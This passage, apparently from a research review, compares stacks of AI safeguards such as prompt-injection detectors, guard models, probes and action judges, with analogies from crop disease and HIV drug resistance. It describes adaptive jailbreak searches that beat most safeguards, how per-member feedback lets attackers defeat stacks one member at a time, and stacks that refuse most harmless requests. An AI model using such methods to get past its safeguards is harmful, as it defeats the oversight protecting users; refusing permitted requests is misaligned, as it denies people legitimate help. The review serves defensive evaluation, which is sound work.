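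This result is weak evidence about diversity, because the DeBERTa classifier flagged all 20 by itself. A second test, with that classifier switched off, is more informative. The stack still blocked 14 of the 20 using the phrase detector and three keyword detectors, none of which flagged more than 8. Different techniques did make up for one another's misses here, but the attacker had targeted only the style detector. Munirathinam didn't run the synonym attacks through the full stack, and the test included no harmless short texts, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Even with 20 catches in 20 attempts, the true miss rate could be as high as 17%.

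Munirathinam also tested the stack on 50 business documents generated from templates, 30 of which contained an injection written in the same tone as the surrounding text. The stack caught 22 of the 30, a recall of 0.733, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. It caught all 18 attempts to steal data, misuse tools or change the model's role, but only 3 of 6 attempts to override instructions and 1 of 6 attempts to extract the model's hidden instructions.

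The DeBERTa classifier was turned off in this test, so the perfect score and the 0.733 come from different stacks as well as different texts. Nobody knows how many of the eight missed injections the classifier would have caught. With only 30 attacks, the true recall could be anywhere from about 55% to 86%.

The style detector caught none of the 30 injections and raised two false alarms, apparently the same two that the whole stack raised. Removing this detector, the most unusual one in the stack, would therefore have improved the stack's results on these documents.

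### Disguises, new subjects and harmless look-alikes

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compares seven detectors on harder inputs than the usual tests contain. Shire and Kim trained the first three detectors in the table and used the others as published. The disguised attacks replace letters with numbers or similar-looking characters, or insert invisible characters. The look-alikes are harmless prompts that discuss security or resemble attacks, such as a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. In the last column, look-alikes appear inside a data format, within padding or after an official-looking prefix.

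| Detector | Disguised attacks caught | False alarms on look-alikes | False alarms on reformatted look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 97% | 41% | 79% |
| DistilBERT | 99% | 47% | 78% |
| DeBERTa | 99% | 38% | 81% |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa | 91% | 22% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 97% | 80% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 32% | 15% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 48% | 18% | 22% |

The first three detectors were trained on the same kinds of disguise used in the test, so their high scores don't show that they could handle a new one. The detectors also use different thresholds, which accounts for some of the variation between rows. Llama Guard's low catch rate is unsurprising, since Meta trained it to recognise harmful content, and many injections contain none.

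Even detectors trained on the same data responded differently when the subject changed. The word-frequency classifier caught 92% of attacks written in the language of programming, while DistilBERT caught only 44%. But both wrongly flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts.

Shire and Kim don't report whether the detectors miss the same injections, so we can only put bounds on their combined catch rate. On the ordinary test set, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of injections and Llama Guard caught 42%. A veto stack of the two would catch between 42%, if Llama Guard catches everything Prompt Guard 2 does, and 79%, if they never catch the same injection.

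The pair's false-alarm rate is easier to estimate. Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 22% of the look-alikes written for the benchmark and 10% of those from public collections, while Llama Guard flagged 10% and 24%, respectively. Because their false alarms are concentrated in different groups, the pair would flag between 23% and 33% of all the look-alikes, compared with 15% and 18% for the two models separately.

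### Different brands, one recipe

A stack of detectors from several brands is not necessarily diverse. Nine of the fifteen detectors in Liu's study, including products from ProtectAI, Meta and TestSavant, are fine-tuned DeBERTa encoders. Two detectors with different names, PIGuard and InjecGuard, gave identical scores on every input, so stacking them would be the same as stacking exact copies.

But detectors built to the same recipe can have very different strengths. Liu set every detector's threshold to give 1% false alarms on each benchmark:

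| Detector | BIPIA injections caught | AgentDojo injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95% | 2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10% | 69% |

BIPIA places injections in emails, tables and answers about code, while AgentDojo places them in the output of an agent's tools. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs in BIPIA's format. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks from another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed these attacks in tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of those in its training data and 56% of the rest, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

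*When Benchmarks Lie* found a related problem in classifiers trained on a mixture of 18 datasets. They scored a random attack above a random harmless text 99.6% of the time, but this fell to 91.2% when the test used a dataset left out of training.

Training data again looks like a better guide than brand or architecture for choosing a second detector. PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 might make a good pair even though they were built in much the same way, but Liu doesn't report how often they miss the same items. PIGuard would also need a much higher threshold to limit false alarms on tool outputs.

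Almost every detector missed most of the injections whose task was harmless and unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of them, the next best detector 39% and the others at most 20%. The detectors that did poorly included small encoders and much larger general-purpose models. PIGuard's training data included BIPIA inputs, which again suggests that this data explains its success.

### No comparison with retrained copies

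None of these studies compared a mixed ensemble with retrained copies of one detector. For some simple detectors, a retrained copy would be useless because it would be identical to the original. Shire and Kim trained their word-frequency classifier with five seeds and got the same model every time. But when they trained DistilBERT and DeBERTa with five seeds each, the copies differed on unfamiliar text. DistilBERT's F1 score on the ordinary test varied by only about 0.2 points between seeds, but it caught an average of 44% of programming attacks, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Some of that spread may arise only because certain copies flag more of everything, but the rest could make it useful to combine retrained copies.

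Shire and Kim published only averages and spreads for these ten models. Publishing each model's verdict on every input would make the missing comparison possible, as it would for Google's probes.

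## Seven different safeguards attacked singly and together

Most of the injection detectors above were tested on texts written in advance. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead used searches that adapted to the safeguard under attack, first against seven jailbreak safeguards one at a time and then against a stack of all seven. They released the study in August 2026 and replaced several of its main results in November.

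### The safeguards and the attackers

The main model they protected was Vicuna 7B, an open chat model from 2023 with weak safety training. They repeated most of the tests on Llama 2 7B, from the same year, which refuses far more readily. Both models had the same seven safeguards:

- a likelihood filter, which looks for improbable stretches of text
- a token-anomaly filter, a simple statistic that flags unusual tokens without using a neural network
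- the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B, which checks both the prompt and the answer
- a linear probe on a middle layer of the protected model
- a linear probe on an early layer
- a refusal-priming prompt, which is extra text that makes the model readier to refuse
- a perturbation aggregator, which garbles the prompt in several ways, collects an answer to each version and returns one of the majority type, either refusal or compliance

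The refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator change what the model generates but never block anything themselves. For the two filters and the two probes, Alotaibi and Ahmed set thresholds meant to flag 1% of ordinary instructions from an outside collection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and used two automated attackers that write fluent text. One is a genetic search, which recombines sentences from a fixed collection, keeps the combinations that work best and varies them again. It tried a median of 720 prompts per request. The other is a language model that rewrites its prompt after reading the target's reply. It tried 24 prompts per request. Both attackers ran three times on every request, so each safeguard faced 300 runs from each attacker. The researchers also tested the plain requests, and the requests with the same fixed suffix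 added to each. A language model not used in the attacks graded the answers.

The table gives the share of attempts that obtained a harmful answer from Vicuna:

| Safeguard | Plain request | Fixed suffix | Genetic search | Attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 7% | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7% | 32% | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | 3% | 32% | 75% | 21% |
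| Middle-layer probe | 3% | 29% | 73% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 3% | 13% | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 3% | 5% | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

Only the guard model substantially reduced the genetic search's success. The aggregator lowered it from 74% to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no detectable difference. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt with the fixed suffix but none of the fluent ones.

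### Three kinds of shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured behaviour-level co-vulnerability, prompt-level co-failure and the failure of the assembled stack. When the harmful request is for a phishing email, the likelihood filter and the guard model are co-vulnerable if one prompt gets the email past the filter and another gets it past the guard model. They co-fail if the same prompt gets past both. The stack fails if a prompt gets past all seven safeguards running in sequence.

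Seven safeguards can form 120 different stacks of two or more, even ignoring order, so tests of single safeguards would be much more useful if they predicted how a stack performs.

### Two attacks on an unprotected model

The genetic search is partly random, so it doesn't succeed on exactly the same requests each time. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times against Vicuna with no safeguard. The φ correlations between pairs of runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore seem to have strongly correlated failures. The φ for a pair of real safeguards is evidence of a shared weakness only if it exceeds 0.620.

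No pair's φ was clearly above 0.620. Across the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs were above 0.620, but the highest, the two probes, exceeded it by only 0.026, and the 95% interval for a single pair was typically about 0.34 wide.

Each run had its own random seed. An earlier version of the study did not ensure this. If searches against two safeguards use the same random numbers and neither safeguard blocks anything, the searches will be identical, and the safeguards' failures will appear almost perfectly correlated.

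The repeated runs also allow a comparison with exact copies, because attacking one safeguard in two separate searches is equivalent to attacking two copies of it separately. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, φ between such runs averaged between 0.421 and 0.651, depending on the safeguard. Pairs of different safeguards had about the same range, so by this measure they look no more diverse than exact copies. But the measure is too noisy to identify copies by, since φ was far below 1 even for copies, which fail on exactly the same prompts.

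Most of the noise comes from the search. When Alotaibi and Ahmed split the grader's repeated judgments of the same answers into two sets, the sets agreed at φ = 0.926. Without seeing the grader's verdicts, one of the two researchers also labelled 618 answers by hand, mostly ones that were difficult for the grader. With these labels, the control fell to 0.594, and no pair exceeded it.

The pairs that include the guard model have a much lower φ, between 0.014 and 0.110, but this mostly reflects unequal failure rates rather than diversity. The guard model failed on 3% of attempts and the likelihood filter on 72%. At those rates φ can't be higher than about 0.11, and the measured value for this pair was 0.110. The likelihood filter therefore failed on practically every request on which the guard model failed, so it would have added practically nothing to the guard model's protection.

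### How much the request itself explains

Some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard is in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the correlation this produces with a model that gives each safeguard $d$ a strength and each request $i$ a difficulty:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = \alpha_d + u_i$$

Here $\alpha_d$ is higher for a weaker safeguard, and $u_i$ is higher for an easier request. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, safeguards fail independently once the request is fixed. The request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. If the safeguards had only request difficulty in common, the 15 pairs without the guard model would have an average φ of 0.487. The actual average was 0.585, so by this estimate difficulty explains 83% of it.

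A second estimate controlled for how often each request succeeded with no safeguard. The average φ then fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Values for individual pairs ranged from 0.002 to 0.268, and the pair of probes again had the highest.

The probes are the most closely related pair, since they read the same network at different depths and learned from the same examples. Degeneracy theory predicts that they would share the most weaknesses, and they did rank highest, but the evidence is fragile. In the August version their φ was 0.75. After adjusting for difficulty, the odds ratio linking their failures was 159, where 1 would mean no link. It fell to 11.8 when the grader judged every answer five times and the majority verdict counted. With different thresholds, it could not be calculated.

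Difficulty depends on the request and the protected model, so an operator can't remove its effect by replacing one weak safeguard with another of a different design. Difficulty would matter less if the safeguards were strong enough to stop the easy requests too.

### The same prompts for every safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed next collected the final prompts from eight genetic searches, one against each safeguard and one against unprotected Vicuna. They gave all 800 prompts to every safeguard and to Vicuna alone.

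The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked no prompts, so both passed on Vicuna's own answer every time. This is why they had a φ of exactly 1 with each other, rather than because they share every weakness, as a φ of 1 would normally mean. Each also had a φ of 1 with no safeguard at all. The token-anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts and the middle-layer probe 30, compared with 786 for the guard model, so these two were also almost the same as having no safeguard.

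This explains why, leaving out the guard model, prompts worked almost as often on the other safeguards (70% of the time) as on the one they were made for (72%). The value of $q$ is high mainly because most of these safeguards would also have missed similar unadjusted prompts, rather than because of strong transfer.

The results for the guard model are more useful. At most 2% of the prompts made for each of the other safeguards obtained a harmful answer through it. The prompts made for the guard model itself succeeded 3% of the time, which is too few successes to measure how many carry over to other safeguards. All these figures come from one run, so there is no control like the 0.620 to compare them with.

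### Attacking the assembled stack

The full stack uses the veto rule and applies the two filters first, then the probes, the guard model, the refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator. Because the guard model stops nearly everything in the genetic search, Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested a stack of the other six safeguards, and four pairs. They predicted each stack's result by counting the requests on which attacks against the individual safeguards had beaten every safeguard in the stack.

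| Stack | Got through | Predicted | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six-member stack let through 57% of requests, compared with 65% for the aggregator alone, but the 95% intervals overlap (51–62% and 59–70%). Adding six safeguards to the guard model made no detectable difference, but only 3% of requests got past the guard, so there was little room for improvement.

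In every stack without the guard model, more requests got through than predicted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between members. Randomness in the search could explain most of it. With no safeguard, one run succeeds on 74% of requests. By the joint-miss formula, two runs that agree at φ = 0.620 both succeed on

$$0.74^2 + 0.620 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

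So for two safeguards that did nothing, this method would predict that 67% of requests get through, when the true figure would be 74%. The two probes, which do almost nothing against this attack, had a predicted rate of 67% and a measured rate of 75%.

The error grows with the number of members because a request counts only if every separate search succeeds on it. Under the fitted difficulty model, six runs against unprotected Vicuna would all succeed on about 48% of requests, or about 55% if requests vary enough in difficulty to reproduce the 0.620. The 47% predicted for the six-member stack is therefore near what six useless safeguards would give. An operator still shouldn't rely on such predictions, but the gap is poor evidence that the safeguards weakened one another.

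The same comparison gave the opposite result in the August version. The separate tests implied that 19% of requests would get past all six members, but the search found no prompt that did so for any of the 100 requests. Two changes in the November version could explain the reversal. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds on outside text instead of the 100 harmless requests they used for testing, and the attack success rate for the token-anomaly filter rose from 35% to 64%. They also started each search against a safeguard or stack from prompts that already worked on unprotected Vicuna. A search may find nothing because the stack is strong or because it started from the wrong prompts.

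### A smaller search that beat the guard model

The second attacker, the language model that rewrites its own prompts, got past the guard model on 19% of attempts (95% interval 15–24%), compared with 3% (2–6%) for the genetic search. The genetic search results had made the guard model look like the only member worth keeping. The second attacker tried only a thirtieth as many prompts, so extra effort can't explain its higher success rate. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the genetic search wraps a request in sentences that the guard model detects as a jailbreak, while the attacker model rewords the request itself until it seems harmless.

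The guard model defeated 81% of these attempts, but 78% failed even with no safeguard. The comparison slightly understates the guard's effect, because searches against a safeguard began with prompts that had worked on the unprotected model. Even so, the guard seems to have added little protection against this attacker.

The refusal-priming prompt had the opposite pattern. It made no difference to the genetic search but cut the attacker model's success from 22% to 7%. These two safeguards are the study's best sign that different safeguards can compensate for each other's weaknesses, since each was strongest against the attack that the other handled badly. But Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test them as a pair, and a larger search might get past the refusal-priming prompt too.

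The result for pairs was the same under both attackers. With the attacker model, two runs against unprotected Vicuna agreed with an average φ of 0.296. Only one of the 15 pairs without the guard model exceeded that average, and the difference of 0.030 is small compared with the variation between runs. Difficulty explained 48% of the average association.

### Harmless requests refused

JailbreakBench matches each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject. Vicuna on its own refused 8 of these 100 harmless requests, and the two filters added none. Refusals rose to 15 with the early-layer probe, 20 with the aggregator, 26 with either the guard model or the middle-layer probe, and 39 with the refusal-priming prompt.

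When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the harmless requests were refused under at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, made up of those 60 and 23 more that no single safeguard had caused Vicuna to refuse. If the safeguards' refusals had been independent, the total would have been 81, and because they overlapped, it should have been below that.

Randomness in a search can't explain this gap, because nobody searched for these prompts and the total was the same in all three runs. Here the members do interact. The refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator change what the model generates, and together they can produce refusals that neither produces alone. The probes then read activations from this altered generation.

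The full stack therefore let through 2% of attacks and refused 83% of harmless requests, while the guard model alone let through 3% and refused 26%. The stack also refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts designed to look suspicious. Both sets of harmless prompts resemble harmful requests, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, but people who ask about medicine, security or crime for good reasons might not.

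### Results on Llama 2

With no safeguard, the genetic search succeeded on only 15% of requests to Llama 2, which made the correlations unstable. The correlations between pairs of runs against the unprotected model were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, too wide a spread for a useful control. After the first two runs, no pair of safeguards exceeded the control, which seemed to confirm the result on Vicuna, but this conclusion no longer held after the third run. Difficulty explained 34% of the association between safeguards, half as much as on Vicuna.

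The stack results were similar where a comparison was possible. Without the guard model, 6.3% of requests got past the other six safeguards, compared with a predicted 1.3%. The refusal-priming prompt alone let through 5.3%. None of 300 attempts got past all seven safeguards, but only 1.3% got past the guard model alone. The full stack also refused every harmless request in both collections. Llama 2 alone refused 50% of the matched requests and 88% of those from OR-Bench.

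The number of prompts a safeguard blocked was a bad guide to its value. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts on Llama 2 (compared with 30 on Vicuna), but hardly any of those 514 would have worked. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 but stopped far more attacks that would have succeeded.

The aggregator may even have helped the attacker. The search succeeded on 50% of requests when it attacked through the aggregator and 15% when there was no safeguard. Most of that difference came from better prompts, since the same prompts worked 42% of the time with the aggregator removed and 53% with it in place. The remaining difference could be chance ($p = 0.09$), but a harmful effect is plausible. The aggregator relies on garbling to make the model refuse most versions of a jailbreak. If garbling makes the model less likely to refuse, most versions may get an answer, and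 the aggregator will return one of those. On Vicuna, however, the same prompts succeeded less often with the aggregator than without it.

### The bearing on degeneracy

Four of these seven safeguards blocked almost none of the genetic search's prompts on Vicuna. Although their mechanisms differed, they weren't degenerate, because they didn't do the job. Their failure to improve a stack is therefore no evidence against combining different safeguards that work. But it shows that an operator can combine four different mechanisms and still have almost no protection against a particular attacker.

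The guard model and the middle-layer probe come closest to a degenerate pair. The guard model blocked 98% of the plain harmful requests and 96% of the genetic search's prompts, while the probe blocked 89% and 0%. As the theory predicts, an attack that completely defeated one left the other working. But Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test these two as a pair, and the guard model would have stopped nearly everything by itself. The probe was also much simpler than those that Anthropic and Google use, and in the August version it was trained on only 520 examples.

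Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test a stack of copies either. Because the guard model provided most of the protection, the natural comparison for their seven-member stack would be several guard models retrained with different seeds. They also did not match stacks on false alarms, so the six-member stack's small advantage over its best member came with many more refusals of harmless requests (82 of 100, compared with 20 for the aggregator).

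Other recent studies are more favourable to mixed stacks, though on easier tests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested combinations drawn from 15 defences. No single defence was best against every attack, but well-chosen combinations stopped many attacks with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Four of the five attacks in the main comparison used templates or prompts optimised on another model. The paper also measured answer quality on ordinary instructions, which are less likely to trigger a refusal than the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in JailbreakBench and OR-Bench.

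Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, provides the clearest evidence that a different mechanism can help when both members work. Yang tested safeguards that decide whether an agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One was a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for patterns. The others were general-purpose language models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked:

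| Pair | Each misses | Both miss | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

The median φ was 0.002 for pairs that combined rules with a judge and 0.342 for pairs of judges. A judge from a different company gave no clear advantage over one from the same company. A member's own accuracy was a poor guide to its value. Extra rules cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed.

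These results are for actions written in advance, and Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection about cloud systems, which they weren't written to cover. Like the likelihood filter, the rules fail independently of the other members only while they still catch something.

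One study does include copies. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroGuard*, compared three copies of Llama 3.1 8B with committees of three different models, using every possible committee from a pool of six. The members voted on whether answers from five chat models were harmful, and the majority decided. The copies had the same weights but sampled their verdicts partly at random, so they could disagree. The figures for the mixed committees are medians:

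| Model that wrote the answers | Harmful answers caught, mixed | Caught, copies | False alarms, mixed | False alarms, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 44% | 50% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4 32B | 41% | 51% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 22% | 31% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 50% | 38% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 68% | 37% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

In every row, the committee that caught more harmful answers also raised more false alarms. Chen and colleagues did not adjust the committees to have equal false alarm rates, so neither kind is clearly better. All the copies came from one model, which may be a better or worse judge than the others in the pool. Testing three copies of each of the six models would help separate the effect of diversity from the quality of the individual judges.

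## Attackers that adapt: pathogens and jailbreakers compared

Most results in favour of mixed stacks come from attacks written in advance, but a determined jailbreaker keeps changing an attack until it works. The nearest equivalent in biology is a parasite or virus that evolves to evade a host's defences. Biologists have often tested whether diversity helps against such pathogens.

### Varied populations and their parasites

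*Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined 102 studies. In experiments, where researchers controlled both the mix of hosts and their exposure, genetic diversity reduced parasitism by about 50% in crops and about 20% in other hosts. Surveys of natural populations showed no consistent link, with an average correlation of −0.03. One possible reason is that heavy parasitism can itself make a population more diverse, because parasites do best against the most common type of host and rarer types then gain ground. *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity-Uncertainty Model*, which combined 48 studies, mainly of animals, also found a modest reduction in parasitism, averaging 0.29 standard deviations.

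Gibson and Nguyen had expected a larger effect in crops. Breeders tend to rely on single genes with large effects, and they know which varieties resist which disease, so they can choose varieties that complement each other. An operator who has measured which attacks each classifier misses could choose classifiers the same way.

The best-known field trial tested mixtures of rice varieties against rice blast, a fungal disease, in Yunnan, China. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu and colleagues, 2000) reports that farmers planted the mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, with single-variety plots for comparison. Susceptible varieties had 94% less severe blast and yielded 89% more in the mixtures than when grown alone.

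These figures describe susceptible plants grown among resistant ones, so they don't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of resistant neighbours. Some of the combinations of varieties that Zhu and colleagues tried did not control blast, according to a summary by ECHOcommunity, an agricultural development site. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* suggests that the trial worked partly because it mixed two subspecies of rice, each with its own specialised strains of the fungus.

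### Different deployments and a single stack

In all of these studies, the diversity was between hosts, as it was among the crabs with different circuits. This is like different companies or products using different classifiers, rather than a single stack combining them. Such diversity limits how far one jailbreak can spread.

Suppose $n$ classifiers are equally common and each deployment uses one of them. An attacker makes a jailbreak for one classifier, and it has a chance $q$ of also working on each of the others. On average it then works on this share of deployments:

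$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)q$$

With five classifiers and a $q$ of 0.1, the jailbreak works on 28% of deployments, compared with 100% if all used the same classifier. With a $q$ of 0.6, it works on 68%. That is about the rate at which the strongest fixed jailbreaks carried over between chat models with different pretraining data.

Resistant plants in a crop mixture also slow the spread of a fungus, because it has to multiply on one plant to reach the next. Strong deployments don't protect weak ones in this way, because a jailbreak can spread through a forum post.

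Variety between deployments doesn't make any single deployment harder to beat, and it can help an attacker who needs only one success. If a given amount of effort has a 10% chance of beating any one classifier, an attacker who puts that effort into each of five classifiers with unrelated weaknesses has a 41% chance of beating at least one. Variety is useful against harms that grow with the number of systems affected, such as an injection sent to thousands of email assistants. It may be counterproductive against someone who wants instructions for a weapon and doesn't care which model provides them.

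### Several drugs against one virus

Drug treatment for HIV is a better model for a stack, because several drugs act on the same virus in the same patient. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) explains why doctors expected three drugs to prevent resistance. Each drug alone is strong enough to shrink the virus population. A virus that mutates to resist one drug still faces two others, so it shouldn't be able to spread unless it acquires several mutations at once.

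That is extremely unlikely. *Comparison of Classifier Fusion Methods for Predicting Response to Anti HIV-1 Therapy* gives the virus's mutation rate as 3.4 in 100,000 per position in its genetic code each time it replicates. If a change at one particular position were enough to defeat each drug, the chance of the necessary changes in a single replication would be:

| Drugs to defeat | Chance |
|---|---|
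| One | 1 in 29,000 |
| Two | 1 in 870 million |
| Three | 1 in 25 trillion |

The chances of resisting each drug multiply only if each drug requires a different mutation. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* gives an example with two cancer drugs, each of which one cell in a million resists. If the cells resist the drugs in unrelated ways, only one in a trillion resists both. But some cells have a pump that expels drugs, and if the pump expels both, that single mechanism is enough to resist the combination.

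This is called cross-resistance. It is common among HIV drugs of the same class, according to *The Phenomenon of Antiretroviral Drug Resistance*, and the usual treatment combines drugs from at least two classes. *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* simulated two cancer drugs and found that giving them together usually worked better than giving them one after the other, but not when cross-resistance was strong.

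Polite refusals changed the verdicts of several guard models with different makers and base models. The trick resembles a bacterial pump that expels several classes of antibiotic. A drug's class helps doctors predict cross-resistance, and shared training data may similarly help predict which classifiers the same jailbreak will fool.

### Resistance one step at a time

HIV still became resistant to three-drug treatments. In one trial that Feder and colleagues reanalysed, 79 of 327 patients developed resistance within two years. The virus resisted only lamivudine in 35 of them, two drugs in 36 and all three in 8. The two drugs were lamivudine and nelfinavir in all but one of the 36. The virus apparently became resistant to the drugs one at a time and in a fairly regular order, although a virus resistant to only one of them should not have been able to spread.

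Feder and colleagues propose that the drugs don't always act together. After a missed dose, the drug that lasts longest in the body may be the only one still working. Some drugs also reach places, such as the brain, that others hardly reach. In either case the virus can become resistant to one drug while the others are absent. Simulations of these two mechanisms reproduced some but not all of the patterns seen in patients, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* adds that if the virus can often escape through a single mutation, drug combinations may work mainly by shrinking the virus population, which leaves fewer viruses to mutate.

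Other patients in the trial took a form of lopinavir instead of nelfinavir. It lasts longer and reaches more of the body, so it leaves lamivudine acting alone less often. Of these 326 patients, 19 (6%) developed resistance, compared with 24% of those who took nelfinavir.

The same problem can arise in a stack if its members don't all work on the same inputs. If one classifier can't handle long prompts and another was trained only on English, an attacker who writes a long prompt in another language may face only one working member, however many the stack contains. Operators should look for kinds of input that only one member can handle.

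### What an attacker learns from a refusal

Mutations arise at random, and many weaken the virus. The most common mutation that confers resistance to lamivudine makes the virus considerably worse at reproducing when the drug is absent. A virus that is resistant to one drug but can't multiply in the presence of the other two leaves no descendants to acquire the next mutation.

A jailbreaker has neither limitation. People and language models can work out why an attempt failed and choose the next change accordingly. They can also reuse a blocked prompt, keeping the parts that worked and changing the rest.

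How much this helps depends on what the attacker can learn from each refusal. Suppose a stack has three members, and any new variation of a prompt has a 10% chance of getting past each one, independently of the others. If the attacker learns only that the stack blocked the prompt, all three members have to miss the same variation, which takes 1,000 attempts on average. If the attacker learns which members raised the alarm, it is possible to work on one member at a time and keep each success. That takes about 10 attempts per member, or 30 in total. In general, for $k$ members and a chance $p$, the average number of attempts falls from

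$$\frac{1}{p^k} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{k}{p}$$

A fourth member would raise the first number from 1,000 to 10,000, but the second only from 30 to 40. Feedback about individual members therefore removes most of the benefit of adding members.

This calculation assumes that a change that helps against one member doesn't undo progress against another. If it does undo progress, the attacker can't work on one member at a time. Leong suggested that classifiers with different tokenisers would create this conflict, but the joint attack that succeeded was against two checkpoints of the same design.

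An operator can unintentionally reveal which classifier blocked a prompt. A refusal before the first word of an answer suggests an input classifier, while an answer that stops partway suggests an output classifier. Showing a numerical score reveals even more, because the attacker can see whether a change to the prompt helped even when the prompt is still blocked.

### Measuring the value of feedback

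Researchers have measured the effect of such knowledge on image classifiers. An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) used full access to the classifiers' weights to attack two sets of four, targeting all four in a set at once. The classifiers in one set had different architectures. The other set consisted of four ResNet18 models, which share an architecture but have different weights, much like retrained copies.

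| Set of four classifiers | All four fail, equal effort on each | All four fail, effort shifted to those not yet beaten | Average failure rate of one member under the shifted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different architectures | 28.2% | 38.0% | 51.1% |
| Same architecture | 28.2% | 41.0% | 57.3% |

When the attacker used feedback to shift effort towards the classifiers that still gave the right answer, its success rate rose by about a third against the mixed set and by nearly half against the matching one. The feedback, rather than another part of the method, seems to explain the gain, because the same method without feedback fooled all four classifiers only 25% of the time in the mixed set and 33% in the matching one. This attacker already had every model's weights, so one that starts with less information might gain more from feedback.

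The table also compares different designs with something close to retrained copies under a joint attack, which the studies of safety classifiers don't do. The mixed set did slightly better, but its members were also harder to beat individually. When the shifted attack beat a typical member of the mixed set, it beat all four about 74% of the time, compared with 72% for the matching set. So using different architectures didn't make the members any less likely to fail together.

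In another test by Bui and colleagues, all three classifiers in a mixed set failed together on 49% of pictures, compared with 54% for a set of three MobileNets. An attack that beat a typical member beat all three 70% of the time in the mixed set and 74% in the MobileNet set. The effect of architecture was small in both tests, and it favoured the mixed set in only one. All of these classifiers had learned from the same pictures, so the tests don't show what happens when models with different training data are combined.

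### The history of image ensembles

By 2017, researchers hoped that several weak defences would add up to a strong one. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this with three detectors of altered pictures, combined so that any one of them could reject a picture. The first detector examined the picture itself. The second used the inner layers of the protected network, much as a probe does. The third checked whether the values in the network's last hidden layer were statistically unusual.

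The attacker knew how all three detectors worked. Without any detectors, fooling the network required an average change of 0.11 on a standard measure of distance between pictures. Fooling the network and getting past all three detectors required 0.18, a change people still couldn't see.

He and colleagues also measured how often an attack made for one detector worked on another, which is the quantity $q$ from the theory:

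| Attack made for | Also beats the picture detector | Also beats the inner-layer detector | Also beats the statistical detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Statistical detector | 21% | 18% | – |

The picture and inner-layer detectors are the closest parallel to a text classifier and a probe. Each stopped about half of the attacks designed to beat the other, so their weaknesses were partly different. The attacker could still find changes that beat both. The statistical detector added little, because nearly every attack that beat either of the others also beat it.

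He and colleagues also tested a defence that combined two techniques, which were meant to make up for each other's weaknesses. One removed small changes spread over many pixels, and the other removed large changes to a few. On handwritten digits, beating the combination required a 23% larger change than beating the stronger technique alone. On colour photographs, the combination was easier to beat than that technique alone.

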